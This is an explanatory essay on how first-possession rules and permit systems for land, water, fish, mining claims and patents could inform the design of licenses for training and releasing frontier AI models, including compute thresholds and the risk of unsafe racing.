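# First-Possession and Permit Systems as Models for Licensing Frontier AI Development

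## What are first-possession and permit systems, and what would an AI license allocate?

First-possession and permit systems are the two main ways governments have assigned rights to things nobody yet owns, such as minerals, wild fish, radio frequencies and frontier land. Under first possession, the right goes to whoever first performs some defined act, such as staking a claim or landing the fish. Under a permit system, people need an authority's permission before they act. Economists and legal scholars have compared the two for decades, mostly for natural resources. Since about 2023, researchers and some legislators have proposed licenses for the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anyone designing such a license faces many of the choices that earlier governments faced with land and fish.

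### The basic terms

Both systems replace open access, in which anyone may use a resource and nobody can keep anyone else out. A road without tolls is an example. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, trace the economics of open access to Frank Knight's 1924 analysis of such roads, which drivers overuse because none of them bears the full cost of driving there.

Open access puts economic rent at risk. Rent is what a resource yields beyond the cost of the labor and capital needed to use it. A free parking space outside a busy shop carries a small rent because it is worth more to the driver than the trouble of pulling in. For a plot of land, Lueck and Miceli write rent as R = f(x) − wx, where x is the amount of labor or other input, f(x) is the output, and w is the price of one unit of input. A sole owner keeps adding labor until the last unit yields only what it costs, which maximizes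 R.

*Original Assignment of Private Property* (Bouckaert, 1999) gives a numerical example of a river in a region that is turning to desert. Each user's effort in drawing water is valued at 10. With 50 users, each gets water worth 60, so the river's rent is 50 × (60 − 10) = 2,500, the highest in the example. Under open access, newcomers can still gain at that point, so they keep coming until there are 90 users. Each then gets water worth 10, equal to the effort of drawing it, and the rent is zero.

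First possession ends open access by giving a right to whoever takes possession first. Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* states the rule that priority of possession establishes priority of legal title. People follow it without any statute when they take a street parking space or a restaurant seat, as Bouckaert notes, and most regard it as natural to respect whoever got there first. The US government applied the same principle to land in the Homestead Act of 1862, which let a family claim 160 acres, pay about 10 dollars, live there continuously for five years and receive a valid title. Settlers took up about 250 million acres this way. A known weakness of the rule is that claimants may spend heavily just to arrive before one another, a loss that economists call rent dissipation.

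A permit is permission that someone must have before acting. Some permits, called qualification licenses, are open to every applicant who meets a standard, with no limit on numbers. A driving license is one example, since one person passing the test doesn't affect another's chances. Capped permits have a fixed total. For example, a town has room for only so many stalls in a street market, so each pitch it grants leaves fewer for other traders.

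### Three choices in any system

The designer of either kind of system must decide what act or approval creates a right, how many rights can exist, and who gets them when demand exceeds supply. These choices can be combined in many ways.

| System | What creates the right | How many rights | Who gets them if demand exceeds supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street parking | Occupying the space | As many as there are spaces | First come |
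| Homestead Act | A claim, a small fee and five years' residence | As many as the land allows | First come |
| Driving license | Passing a test | No limit | Does not arise |
| Tradable fishing quota | A regulator's allocation | A fixed total | Usually existing fishers, by past catch |

A first-possession rule rewards different kinds of effort depending on which act counts as possession. In *Pierson v. Post*, an 1805 New York case about a wild fox, the judges split over whether a hunter gained possession through hot pursuit or only through physical capture. According to Lueck and Miceli, the usual rule among nineteenth-century whalers was that a whaler owned an animal only while the harpoon held it fast. For the aggressive sperm whale, the first harpoon to strike was enough, so long as the crew kept up a fresh pursuit.

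The act that establishes possession may also cover more or less of the resource. Lueck (1995), in *The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law*, distinguishes possession of a whole stock from possession of a one-time flow from it. A hunter who can claim a living bison herd has a reason to look after it, while one who owns only the animals he kills has a reason to kill them quickly. Possession also doesn't have to be physical. Patently-O (2026), a patent-law publication, describes possession of an invention as a legal fiction, because nobody can physically hold an idea, but says the fiction still settles competing claims and gives public notice of who holds the right. Lawmakers who wanted to attach rights to AI development would likewise have to choose deliberately which act establishes them.

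Fish and land are naturally limited, but there is no natural limit on the number of driving licenses or, in any obvious sense, AI models. One company can train a model without preventing another from doing the same. Chips and electricity are scarce, but they already have owners and prices. Licenses to train AI models would be scarce only if a government decided to limit their number.

When there are too few rights to go round, an authority has five main ways to choose among applicants. It can serve them in the order they apply. It can give free permits to existing users, usually in proportion to past use, which is called grandfathering. It can also have officials select the applicants they judge best, hold a lottery, or auction the rights to the highest bidders.

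Grandfathering, which allocates permits according to past use, combines the two systems. Regulators have given out fishing quotas by historical catch and American sulfur dioxide permits by historical emissions. Lueck and Miceli argue that this is better seen as another form of first possession than as a giveaway, as some economists call it, because a firm's share depends on what it took before the permits existed. They say it protects early users' investments and avoids the cost of an auction. But basing shares on past use could be a drawback in an industry where the regulator worries that the early users are moving too fast.

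Auctions require work that their supporters sometimes overlook. The authority has to define what it is selling, secure the right so that buyers will pay for it, and run the sale. Bouckaert's extreme case is an invention, which the auctioneer would have to invent before describing it to bidders. That difficulty rules out auctioning future AI models, but not auctioning permission to try to build one, which is much easier to define.

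### Frontier models, training runs and compute thresholds

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. This definition is close to the one in the voluntary commitments that 16 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had earlier defined frontier models by their danger, as highly capable models that could have abilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they proposed apply before anyone knows what a model can do, and they acknowledged that the definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

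Developers make such a model in a training run. The model starts as a structure of random numbers with no abilities. Thousands of specialized chips, or many more, then pass huge amounts of data through it and adjust the numbers until the model can write software or solve mathematical problems. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that the largest runs take months and use a large part of a company's computing power, so even the leading companies manage only one or two a year.

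A run's training compute is the amount of arithmetic it uses. This is a crude measure, and Belfield concedes that regulating by capability and risk would be more direct. But people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even after release, while a developer can estimate compute in advance. That is a decisive advantage for a regulator who must rule on a run before it begins, and it explains why lawmakers have relied on compute thresholds, which are legal cutoffs set at a given number of operations.

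California's transparency law for frontier AI sets its training threshold at 10^26 operations, about five times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The text, in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the computing used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. It also treats a company as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model. The law imposes duties to publish and report but does not require a license.

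Few companies work at this scale, though the exact number depends on what one counts. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, estimated that five to eight fall under the California law's stricter tier, which covers frontier developers with revenue above 500 million dollars. Brookings wrongly stated on the same page that no existing model had reached 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first to do so. The estimate of the number of firms is still plausible as a rough figure. Belfield arrives at 5 to 10 companies worldwide, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the five American developers with the most computing capacity in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI also counts the leading Chinese laboratories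 as frontier developers, because they compete on capability with fewer resources.

A fixed threshold will not keep the group this small. In 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Over the same period, it expected the number of new models within a factor of ten of the year's largest run to reach only about 11 a year. So a threshold that covers only the leaders today would, if left unchanged, cover many followers within a few years. California's legislature anticipated this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, with the first due by January 1, 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training starts that the law will apply.

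The threshold could instead adjust automatically. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the top ten by training compute when it was released. This definition keeps the class small indefinitely, but a company planning a training run could not be sure whether its model would qualify, because that would depend on what its rivals were doing.

### A license to train and a license to release

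Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages, any of which could need a license: assembling the hardware, training the model, and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a license for the data center, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers.

A regulator deciding on a license to release can test the finished model, while one deciding on a license to train has only a plan to examine. Belfield suggests that the developer might submit a structured argument that the training run is acceptably safe, with evidence on expected abilities, security and planned tests, much as operators of nuclear plants do. Such a forecast may be badly wrong, since new abilities have often surprised developers.

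But a license to release comes too late for some of the dangers. In Smith's example, a rival country steals the model from a poorly secured computing cluster before any release. A developer can also use a model internally without ever releasing it. A release license also does little about the race to train, except by making the reward less certain. Smith mentions a compromise in which the government licenses only deployment but refuses the license if the developer trained the model carelessly. This would give developers a reason to take care from the start, although refusing a license could not undo a theft. American practice in 2026 centers on release. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a voluntary review before models reach the public. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was calling the arrangement a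 de facto licensing system, though the administration had not published its framework.

A license to train would allocate permission to carry out a training run above some threshold, probably for a limited time and on conditions about security and testing. It would not confer ownership of an idea or a guaranteed place in the market. It could still be very valuable, especially if the government capped the number of licenses. How officials allocated them would affect developers' behavior long before the first one took effect. Developers race unsafely when they cut back on testing or security to get ahead of one another, and a rule that rewards the earliest or largest developer could make this worse. Smith also warns that heavy or overbroad requirements could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. The question is which way of allocating licenses would discourage unsafe racing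 and still leave room for companies that have not yet reached the frontier.

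## Why does giving a resource to the first taker cause a race?

Under first possession, anyone who waits for the best time to start using a resource will probably find it already taken. People therefore claim it early, while it is still worth less than what they give up to take it. Barzel (1968) made this argument about inventions in *Optimal timing of innovations*. Haddock later applied it to a single plot of farmland, using simple numbers.

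### Settling a farm ten years too early

Haddock's farmers live in the East, where their labor and equipment earn 200 a year. An empty plot in the West has room for one farm. Because the western population is growing, the same labor and equipment would earn 10 more there each year than the year before, reaching 200 in some year t. They would earn less than in the East before then (190 in t − 1, 180 in t − 2) and more afterward (210 in t + 1). The discount rate is 10 percent, so 110 next year is worth the same as 100 now.

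The best time to move is year t. A farmer who settles then earns 10 more than in the East after one year, 20 more after two, and so on forever. The plot's rent is the value of this surplus in year t, which is 10/1.1 + 20/1.1² + 30/1.1³ + … = 1,100.

A farmer who already owned the plot would wait until t and collect the whole 1,100. If nobody owns it, a farmer can secure it for good by moving in t − 1, at a cost of only 10 in lost income. Other farmers can see this, so one of them will accept a loss of 20 and then 10 to move in t − 2. Counting from the date of the move, settling a year earlier lowers the farmer's income by 10 in each year, and 10 a year forever is worth 110. Settling n years early therefore leaves a surplus of 1,100 − 110n.

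| Year of settlement | Western income that year | Surplus, valued in that year | Surplus, valued in year t |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 200 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| t − 1 | 190 | 990 | 1,089 |
| t − 5 | 150 | 550 | 886 |
| t − 9 | 110 | 110 | 259 |
| t − 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Competition stops at t − 10. The settler starts on half the eastern income and takes ten years to get back to it, and those losses exactly cancel the gains that follow. The plot is now farmed, but society is no richer than if the land had stayed empty forever. This is complete rent dissipation. Haddock contrasts it with new firms entering a monopolized industry, where the monopolist's losses become lower prices for buyers. In the race for land, nobody receives what the settler gives up, because the crops he would have grown in the East are never produced.

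Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Rights and Property Law*, give a more general version in which claiming has a one-time cost C and the yearly rent grows at a rate g, below the interest rate r. A lone claimant waits until the yearly rent equals rC, the interest saved by putting off the cost for another year. Racers claim as soon as the present value of all future rent covers the cost, when the yearly rent is only (r − g)C. Suppose claiming costs 1,000, interest is 10 percent and the rent grows at 5 percent. A lone claimant would wait for a rent of 100 a year, while racers would claim at 50, about 14 years sooner.

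These results depend on Barzel's assumption that whoever claims the resource collects its full value to society, which, as Abramowicz points out in *Patent Auctions*, Barzel acknowledged was a strong one. The assumption is reasonable for a farm, but an inventor usually captures only part of an invention's value and would tend to start too late without competition. A race counteracts that delay, and Barzel conceded that the net effect could go either way. If early use instead harms people outside the race, the damage is greater than the farm example suggests. Either case could apply to frontier AI.

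Haddock considers several ways to save the rent. A tax on the western farm exactly equal to its growing advantage would remove any reason to hurry, but officials would need detailed information to set it and could easily discourage useful investment. Haddock thinks it would be better for the government to take title to the land and auction it. Bidders would offer up to 1,100 for the plot in year t, and the money would go to the treasury instead of being lost in a race. A bidder who knew that the land was worth more than others believed could outbid them and start using it sooner. Haddock doesn't extend the criticism to existing owners, even those who obtained their titles through a wasteful race, because the waste is in the past and taking the titles away would only discourage investment.

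### When one claimant has an advantage

A race destroys the whole value of a resource only when the rivals are equally good at claiming it. Lueck and Miceli, restating Lueck's 1995 model, show that less is lost when one rival has an advantage. Suppose that only one farmer earns 200 in the East and the next-best candidate earns 230. The rival gives up more by moving, and breaks even by settling in t − 7, when the western farm yields 130. The first farmer needs to arrive only just before then. The surplus is worth 330 at that date, compared with 564 if the farmer could safely have waited until t, so the race destroys about two-fifths of the value.

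The 330 equals the value of a permanent advantage of 30 a year. A larger advantage would save more. If the rival earned 300 in the East, the rival would not want the plot before year t, and the first farmer could wait almost until the ideal date.

Whether claimants race also depends on what they know about one another. In the example, the first farmer hurries for fear of the rival. Lueck and Miceli cite game theory showing that if everyone knows everyone else's costs, the weaker claimants will see that they cannot win and stay out, so the strongest has no need to hurry. But if anyone can acquire the best claimant's methods by spending enough, the claimants become equal again and the rent disappears. Lueck and Miceli think this extreme case is unlikely because talent and luck are hard to buy, but they expect most advantages to fade as others learn to copy them.

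Lueck concluded that rights should be granted early, while claimants still differ most, and argued that existing law tends to do this where a race is likely. Differences among claimants can also make reform harder. According to *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, a study of oil, gas and fisheries, users with low costs find the best spots and earn good rents even when anyone may enter. They have adapted well to open access, and the other users cannot offer them enough to give it up.

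### Claiming the stock or capturing the flow

The farmers compete for a whole stock, while hunters and oil drillers often compete for a flow, one animal or one barrel at a time, because guarding the entire herd or reservoir would cost too much. In Lueck's account, people racing for a stock spend too much before anyone owns it, but they don't damage the resource. In a race for a flow, people own only what they have captured, so they keep racing for as long as anything remains and may damage the source. Haddock's example is an oil field under many small properties, where each owner drills too many wells and pumps too fast, which reduces the field's total yield.

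Oliar and Stern (2019), in *Right on Time*, imagine a fishery where combined profit peaks at 10 dollars a day with three boats. As on Bouckaert's river, newcomers keep entering while they can cover their costs, and with six boats the combined profit falls to 1 dollar a day.

Epstein (2020), replying to Oliar and Stern, argues that we should not expect rules of possession to solve this problem, because they exist to settle disputes between rival hunters with as little conflict as possible. If hunters are taking too many animals, the government should limit the catch directly. A catch limit would protect the fish, but Haddock's analysis implies that it would not protect the rent. When the total is fixed, an extra boat cannot add to it, so its owner spends money on reaching the fish before the others do. Haddock, following an earlier study of fisheries by Scott Gordon, considers this spending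 a bigger loss than the depletion of the stock. To save the rent as well, someone must also control how people catch the fish. Lueck observes that lawmakers have typically responded by limiting who may enter and restricting the transfer of access rights.

### Awarding the right early or late

Lawmakers can set possession to begin at different points in a pursuit. Oliar and Stern compare early awards, which go to the first person seriously committed to the pursuit, with late awards, which go to the first person to gain control of the resource.

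An early award may go to someone who can start quickly but can't finish the job. The resource then lies unused, and more capable people stay away or have to buy the winner out. A late award screens out such claimants, but it prolongs the contest. More people may spend more money on the same pursuit, and all but one of them will get nothing.

Late awards can also attract too few contestants. In the fishery, each crew can be fairly sure of catching something. Oliar and Stern contrast this with a drug company that must spend 1 billion dollars over five years for a chance at a patent worth 1.5 billion. If two equally able companies ran the full program, each would spend 1 billion for an even chance of 1.5 billion, an expected loss of 250 million, so either might reasonably decide not to start. They would have even more reason not to start if a latecomer could copy the early steps and overtake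 whoever paid for them.

In their account, the best moment to assign ownership is when waiting a little longer would do no more good than harm. The whalers' two customs show this balance. The usual rule worked well enough for right whales, which were slower and more docile. Sperm whales fought and dived, and crews often had to cut the line to save their boat. Under the usual rule, a crew that had spent several days tiring out a whale would then have lost its claim. No whaling community gave a whale to the first crew to lower a boat, which would have sent boats out too soon, and none waited until the whale was dead.

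Rivals also need to know when the race is over. A harpoon in a whale on the open sea is easy to see, but hunters in a dense forest have trouble telling who is closest to a fox. Oliar and Stern say courts have leaned toward late awards because actual control is usually the clearer sign that someone has won.

Allen's reply, which shares the main title *Right on Time*, accepts much of this but rejects the economics behind it. Allen's first objection is that giving a right to the wrong person does no lasting harm if that person can easily sell it. George Selden obtained an early patent on the automobile, although Henry Ford was far better placed to build cars. If bargaining cost nothing, Ford would have bought the patent. Early awards would then always be better, because production could begin sooner. In practice, the cost of defining, policing and trading rights prevents this. The Selden patent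 led to long litigation, in which a court held in 1911 that Ford had not infringed it.

Allen also argues that a longer race is not necessarily more wasteful, because people will spend up to what they expect to win whether the contest lasts six minutes or ten years. The last person to enter therefore always gains nothing. A stronger claimant may still gain more than they spend, so Allen's argument is compatible with Lueck's result.

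Allen has the stronger argument about duration. A short race for a large prize can consume as many resources as a long one, and Oliar and Stern themselves remark that a sprinter trains as hard as a marathon runner for the same prize. But their practical advice still holds, because it rests largely on how easily rivals can observe a claim and how costly it is to transfer the right to someone who can make better use of it. Allen agrees that these factors matter and praises their account of the whalers.

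### Kitch's case for early, broad claims

Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, went furthest in defending early awards. He compared a patent to a mining claim, which let a prospector who had found signs of ore develop the site without rivals, while most economists saw it as a reward for inventing. An inventor likewise only had to show that a device worked, however badly. Chester Carlson could patent xerography when its copies were still too poor to use, and anyone who later built a much better copier on the same principle would still infringe. The first commercial xerographic product came 13 years after the invention was ready to patent, and for the zip fastener the gap was 32 years.

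Kitch argued that a single patent owner could organize the work of developing an idea. Fishing crews can see one another's boats, but a company can investigate a technical idea in secret, fail, and leave no trace, so the next company repeats the same mistakes. When one firm holds the patent, others have little reason to invest in improving the idea without first making a deal with that firm, which can then share what is known and steer them away from duplicate work. The owner can also pay for development and marketing without fear that imitators will take the benefit, and can discuss the idea with possible partners without losing control of it.

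Some critics of the theory doubted that one owner would do the job well. Robert Merges and Richard Nelson, whom Abramowicz quotes, accepted that rivalry wastes some effort but thought it more likely to produce rapid progress than control by one or a few organizations. Golden (2025) examines a related concern that, when patent standards are low, easily won rights to minor advances may block more important ones or draw effort away from them.

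The other objection is that an early claim only starts the race earlier. If having a promising idea brings exclusive control of a whole field, companies will compete to have the idea first. Bamzai's *The Wasteful Duplication Thesis in Natural Monopoly Regulation* traces this objection through the literature and extends it to other exclusive rights. Firms spend on lobbying when officials choose the winner and on preparing to bid when there is an auction. Bamzai agrees with Lueck that awarding a right early helps only when some contestants have a real advantage at that stage.

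Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, identified actual patent races and found them to be common, especially in information technology. To estimate the effect of winning, they compared firms on either side of a sharp dividing line. Winners did more follow-on innovation, and it stayed closer to the subject of the patent. This fits Kitch's picture of an owner developing a claim, but it doesn't establish that the field as a whole advanced faster, because a patent that encourages the winner may also discourage the losers.

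### Duffy's answer: the right also ends sooner

In *Rethinking the Prospect Theory of Patents*, Duffy (2004) accepted that there would be a race but argued that it could benefit the public. A patent lasts for a fixed term, so the earlier an inventor claims it, the earlier it expires. Companies racing for a patent are in effect bidding to give the invention to the public soonest. Duffy compared this with a proposal by the economist Harold Demsetz for services such as water supply, where one company can serve everyone most cheaply. Companies would compete beforehand for the right to be the only supplier, and the public would benefit from the terms they offered.

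Suppose the farm's numbers describe an invention, and the right lasts 20 years from the claim instead of forever. The prize is now smaller, so racers claim in t − 6 rather than t − 10. This delay is Haddock's reason for favoring limited terms. The right then runs out after t + 13, six years sooner than if the inventor had waited until t. Compared with waiting, the public's share of the surplus, valued in year t, rises from about 490 to about 695, but the total falls from 1,100 to about 780 because the invention runs at a loss for its first six years.

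Under the assumptions of the farm example, earlier patenting of this kind benefits the public but isn't efficient, although Abramowicz takes Duffy to mean that it necessarily is. The case for racing is stronger if the patent holder charges high prices that keep many people from using the invention, or if the invention brings large benefits that its owner cannot capture. Both are common. But the public's benefit depends on receiving something useful when the right ends. A permanent title to land never ends, and a permit that lapses may leave nothing for others to use.

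### Where first possession does well

Haddock, the harshest critic of first possession cited here, accepts it only for inventions and other things that nobody can yet describe to bidders. In those cases, giving a right to whoever finds the thing first may be the only practical way to get people to look for it. Haddock would still limit how long the right lasts, and would not use the rule merely because a resource has no owner. For example, a fifteenth-century monarch who wanted new lands explored could have auctioned the right to discover them.

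Water in the American West is a more favorable example. In *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, Leonard and Libecap studied a system used in 18 western states, focusing on Colorado. People gained rights in order of priority by finding water and putting it to beneficial use. Leonard and Libecap judge the system efficient compared with the feasible alternatives, even though claimants at any given time were equally ignorant of where the best sites lay, which might lead to a poor outcome in the model of equal racers. The system encouraged valuable searching, and it kept down the cost of marking out and enforcing rights because a claimant had to describe only the immediate diversion of water.

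The water claimants also had to do something useful to qualify. Oliar and Stern regard this as the great strength of possession as a test. Awarding farmland to whoever starts cultivating it rewards work people would have done anyway, whereas awarding it to the best-dressed person at City Hall would only encourage people to buy clothes. The advantage weakens when the resource is awarded at an earlier step, because that step may have less to do with eventual use. For example, giving a fox to the first person to mount a horse would reward riding, even though a farmer on foot might catch the fox.

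Speed can itself be useful. Oliar and Stern cite Allen's earlier argument that rapid settlement under the Homestead Act helped the US government secure its claims to western land and made those claims cheaper to enforce. A settler who came too early by the standard of Haddock's farm may therefore have come at the right time for the government. The settler's own claim depended on the government's willingness to defend it. American Indians had possessed the same land first, but this gave them no title because the government did not recognize them as its legal owners.

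## What did claim staking do on mining frontiers?

A homesteader could see the land before claiming it, but ore is harder to give away because nobody knows where it lies until someone has looked. The United States therefore lets people search much of its federal land without permission and keep the minerals they find. The General Mining Law of 1872 sets the terms and still governs gold, silver, copper and other hard-rock minerals. Its rules grew out of the California gold camps, and the record since then shows how first possession has affected racing, speculation and entry.

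### How a claim works

A prospector starts by looking for minerals on federal land that is open to claims. Light searching with hand tools needs no permit. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), a claim is not valid until the claimant has made a discovery inside its boundaries. A few flecks of gold do not count as a discovery. Since 1894 the Interior Department has asked whether a sensible person, given the find, would be justified in spending more time and money to develop a mine.

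The claimant also has to locate the claim, which means marking it out on the ground. Under *43 CFR Part 3832*, this includes marking the corners and posting a notice with the claimant's name, the date and a description. The permitted size depends on the deposit. The Bureau of Land Management's *Explanation of Location* limits a lode claim, which covers a vein or other ore in solid rock, to 1,500 feet along the vein and 600 feet across, or a little over 20 acres. A placer claim covers loose deposits such as gold-bearing gravel. According to the Gold Prospectors Association of America's *How to File a Mining Claim*, one person can take up to 20 acres in a placer claim, and a group of eight or more can take 160. The 1872 law does not limit how many claims a person may hold.

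The bureau manages most of this land, and its *Mining Claim Filing and Fee Requirements* (2026) lists the charges for recording and keeping a lode claim.

| Step | What the claimant does | Federal charge, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Files the notice and a map within 90 days of location | $274, including the first year's fee |
| Holding, usual route | Pays a fee by September 1 each year | $200 |
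| Holding, small miners | Does the yearly work and files proof by December 30; open only to people with ten claims or fewer nationwide | $15 |

Claimants must also record with the county. They can claim minerals freely, but they need the bureau's approval before they start full-scale mining.

For more than a century, a claimant could also buy the land by obtaining a document called a patent (unrelated to patents on inventions). The claimant had to spend at least $500 on labor or improvements, prove the discovery, and pay $5 an acre for a lode claim or $2.50 for a placer claim. Congress has blocked new applications since October 1994. People can still mine an unpatented claim for as long as they maintain it, and they owe the federal government no royalty on what they extract.

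Under mining law, discovery is supposed to come before staking, but miners often have to stake the ground before they can afford to drill it. Until they find something, the courts protect them against rivals only while they occupy the claim and work steadily toward a discovery. The sperm whalers' rule of fresh pursuit worked similarly.

### The gold camps

California's gold miners wrote their own rules because no one else was making any. The federal government had earlier tried permits in the lead country around Galena, Illinois. From 1824 to 1846, it gave miners exclusive permission to work particular ground and collected 10 percent from the licensed smelters. Clay and Wright (2012), in *Gold Rush Legacy*, judge that this went reasonably well in the 1820s. In the 1830s many smelters stopped paying, with help from the government's own agents, and by 1848 the government had abolished all the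 offices that dealt with minerals on public land. James Marshall found gold at Sutter's mill in January 1848. Less than three weeks later, the American commander in California, apparently unaware of the find, abolished the Mexican mining rules without replacing them. Congress considered licenses, leases, auctions and land sales for the gold fields, but passed no mining law until 1866.

Clay and Wright cite estimates that at least 101,000 people came to California overland from 1848 to 1850 and 75,000 came by sea in 1849 and 1850. By the end of 1850, about 3 percent of all American-born men aged 20 to 40 were there.

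At first a miner held a spot by leaving tools in the hole. As the diggings filled up, miners met and wrote codes for each district. Clay and Wright collected 52 codes from 1850 to 1852. All of them limited the size of a claim, 47 limited how many claims a miner could hold, and 42 required the holder to work the claim or lose it. Early placer claims ran about 10 feet along the stream, according to the *Mineral Survey Procedures Guide* (1980), and an early lode claim was usually 100 feet by 50. The 1872 mining law allows lode claims 180 times that area. *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession*, which draws on 128 codes from 1850 to 1867, reports that the Springfield district made miners work at least one day in three during the season, and that Jamestown gave them three days to dig a ditch a foot wide and a foot deep.

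Economists disagree about what these codes were for. John Umbeck, who studied them in the 1970s, saw them as contracts that made claims secure. In his account, miners were about equally able to use force, so they agreed to respect one another's claims instead of fighting over them. Clay and Wright think this overlooks how miners worked. Only a few deposits were rich, and a miner usually worked a claim just long enough to find out whether it was one of them before moving on. Miners usually got a claim by jumping one, which meant taking over ground that its holder seemed to have abandoned. A holder who returned to find someone else digging had to prove that he had kept up the required work, and having been there first was not enough. People without claims could also vote at the miners' meetings, and they had no reason to support rules that would let the first arrivals keep the whole district.

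Clay and Wright's earlier paper, *Order Without Law?*, concludes that the codes produced constant insecurity and litigation. The codes' contents support this conclusion, as 42 of the 52 required miners to work their claims but only four defined abandonment, which left room for disputes over whether a claim had been abandoned. Umbeck still has a point about violence, since Clay and Wright agree that the codes controlled it and let miners spend most of their energy on mining.

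The small claims and strict work rules also left little to gain from staking ground early and leaving it idle. Haddock's farmer wins the plot forever, but a Californian who arrived first got a few feet of stream bank, and only for as long as he kept digging. The rules did nothing, however, to slow the rush to California or the hunt for the next rich spot. Gold output and the number of miners both peaked in 1852, and output then declined gradually until 1865. The historian Rodman Paul estimated that an ordinary miner earned about $20 a day in 1848 and about $5 in 1853. Open access would be expected to cause such a decline, but the best gravel was also running out, and it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to each.

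### The rush for oil under placer claims

Congress confirmed in 1897 that people could claim oil land under the placer rules, but those rules suited oil poorly. A gold miner could make a discovery with a pan, while an oil claimant had to finish an expensive well. Until then, the claimant had only the limited protection that courts gave to people working on their claims. Claimants were racing for the oil as well as for title, since a neighbor who finished a well first could start draining the field. Companies that wanted more than 20 acres used the names of seven other people to claim 160.

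In 1909 the director of the US Geological Survey warned that private claimants were taking California's oil land so fast that the government would have none left within months. It would then have to buy back oil it had practically given away, including fuel for the navy. That September, President Taft closed about three million acres in California and Wyoming to new oil claims. Many people doubted he had the power to do this, and some kept staking claims. The Supreme Court upheld the order in 1915 in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.*, which concerned a Wyoming claim staked six months after the order. Congress moved oil to a leasing system in 1920.

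The oil rush fits Haddock's model better than the gold rush does. Prospectors in California at least produced information about where the gold was. By 1909 oil companies had a good idea of which districts held oil, so the placer rules rewarded them mainly for drilling sooner than they otherwise would have. Once a resource's location is known, first possession has much less searching to reward and mostly makes people hurry.

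### Idle claims and what it costs to hold them

Speculation means holding a claim to resell it or block others, without using it. The camps made this difficult, since a miner could lose a claim by neglecting it for a few days. The 1872 law was much more lenient, requiring only $100 worth of work on each claim a year. Congress never raised the figure, so its real value fell with inflation. Holders filed their own sworn statements of the work with the county. Some did little more than scrape the same trench with a bulldozer every summer.

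The result was a huge stock of unmined claims. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court repeated an estimate that by 1975 there were more than six million claims on federal land outside the national forests, and claims were thought to cover more than half of the land inside the forests. Many had been dormant for decades. Because there was no federal register, a company that wanted to explore an area could not easily find out who else had claims there or whether they were valid. Some people staked ground to get a cheap cabin site, or staked it in the path of a planned project in the hope that someone would pay them to leave. In 1955, Congress restricted non-mining uses of new claims.

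A 1976 law finally required holders to record their claims with the Bureau of Land Management and file again every year, or lose them. This eliminated many abandoned claims, but some people lost claims they were still working. The Locke family, who ran a profitable gravel business on ten claims in Nevada, filed on December 31, one day late, because the statute required filing "prior to December 31." The Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture.

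The bigger change came in 1993, when a fee of $100 a claim, plus $25 to locate a new one, replaced the yearly work for most holders. Within about a year, holders gave up more than half of all recorded claims. Few of them can have valued those claims much if they dropped them over $100. A fee is much easier to enforce than a work rule, because an official only has to check whether the money has arrived. It also raises revenue instead of making holders pay for pointless trenches.

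The fee does not make anyone mine, because paying it fully satisfies the work requirement under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Paying maintenance, location, and oil shale fees*. The bureau has doubled the fee since 1993, but its *Required Fees for Mining Claims or Sites* (2024) shows that it bases the increases on consumer prices, so the real cost has hardly changed. A company can hold 500 lode claims, covering about 10,000 acres, for $100,000 a year. That is enough to discourage people from hoarding worthless ground, but it would not deter a large company that wanted to keep a rival away from a good deposit. A government that relied on a flat fee to stop firms from hoarding AI training licenses would have the same problem.

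A strict work requirement, like those in the mining camps, prevents hoarding but makes people dig when it would be better to wait. A lenient one prevents neither hoarding nor premature digging. American law now requires work only from people with ten claims or fewer, for whom a fee of $200 a claim might be a burden.

### Who could stake, and who ended up with the mines

Staking a claim cost little, but the right to do so was never open to everyone. Eight of the 52 mining codes that Clay and Wright studied restricted foreign miners. In April 1850 California imposed a license fee of $20 a month on miners who were not citizens. It repealed the fee the next year after merchants and newspaper editors objected, then introduced a lower one in 1852. The 1872 law reserved claims for citizens and people who had declared that they intended to become citizens. Chinese immigrants, the second-largest group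 of foreign-born miners in the West, generally could not become citizens at the time.

People who were allowed to stake claims often did not keep the mines. Camp rules favored individual miners, but *Efficiency and/or Fairness?* argues that larger operations had strong cost advantages from very early in the gold rush. Miners needed teams to divert rivers, and later they needed machinery to crush rock from deep underground. The rules did loosen somewhat. *The Extralegal Origins of First Possession* finds that permitted claim sizes tended to grow, partly because a miner needed more land to make a living on poorer ground.

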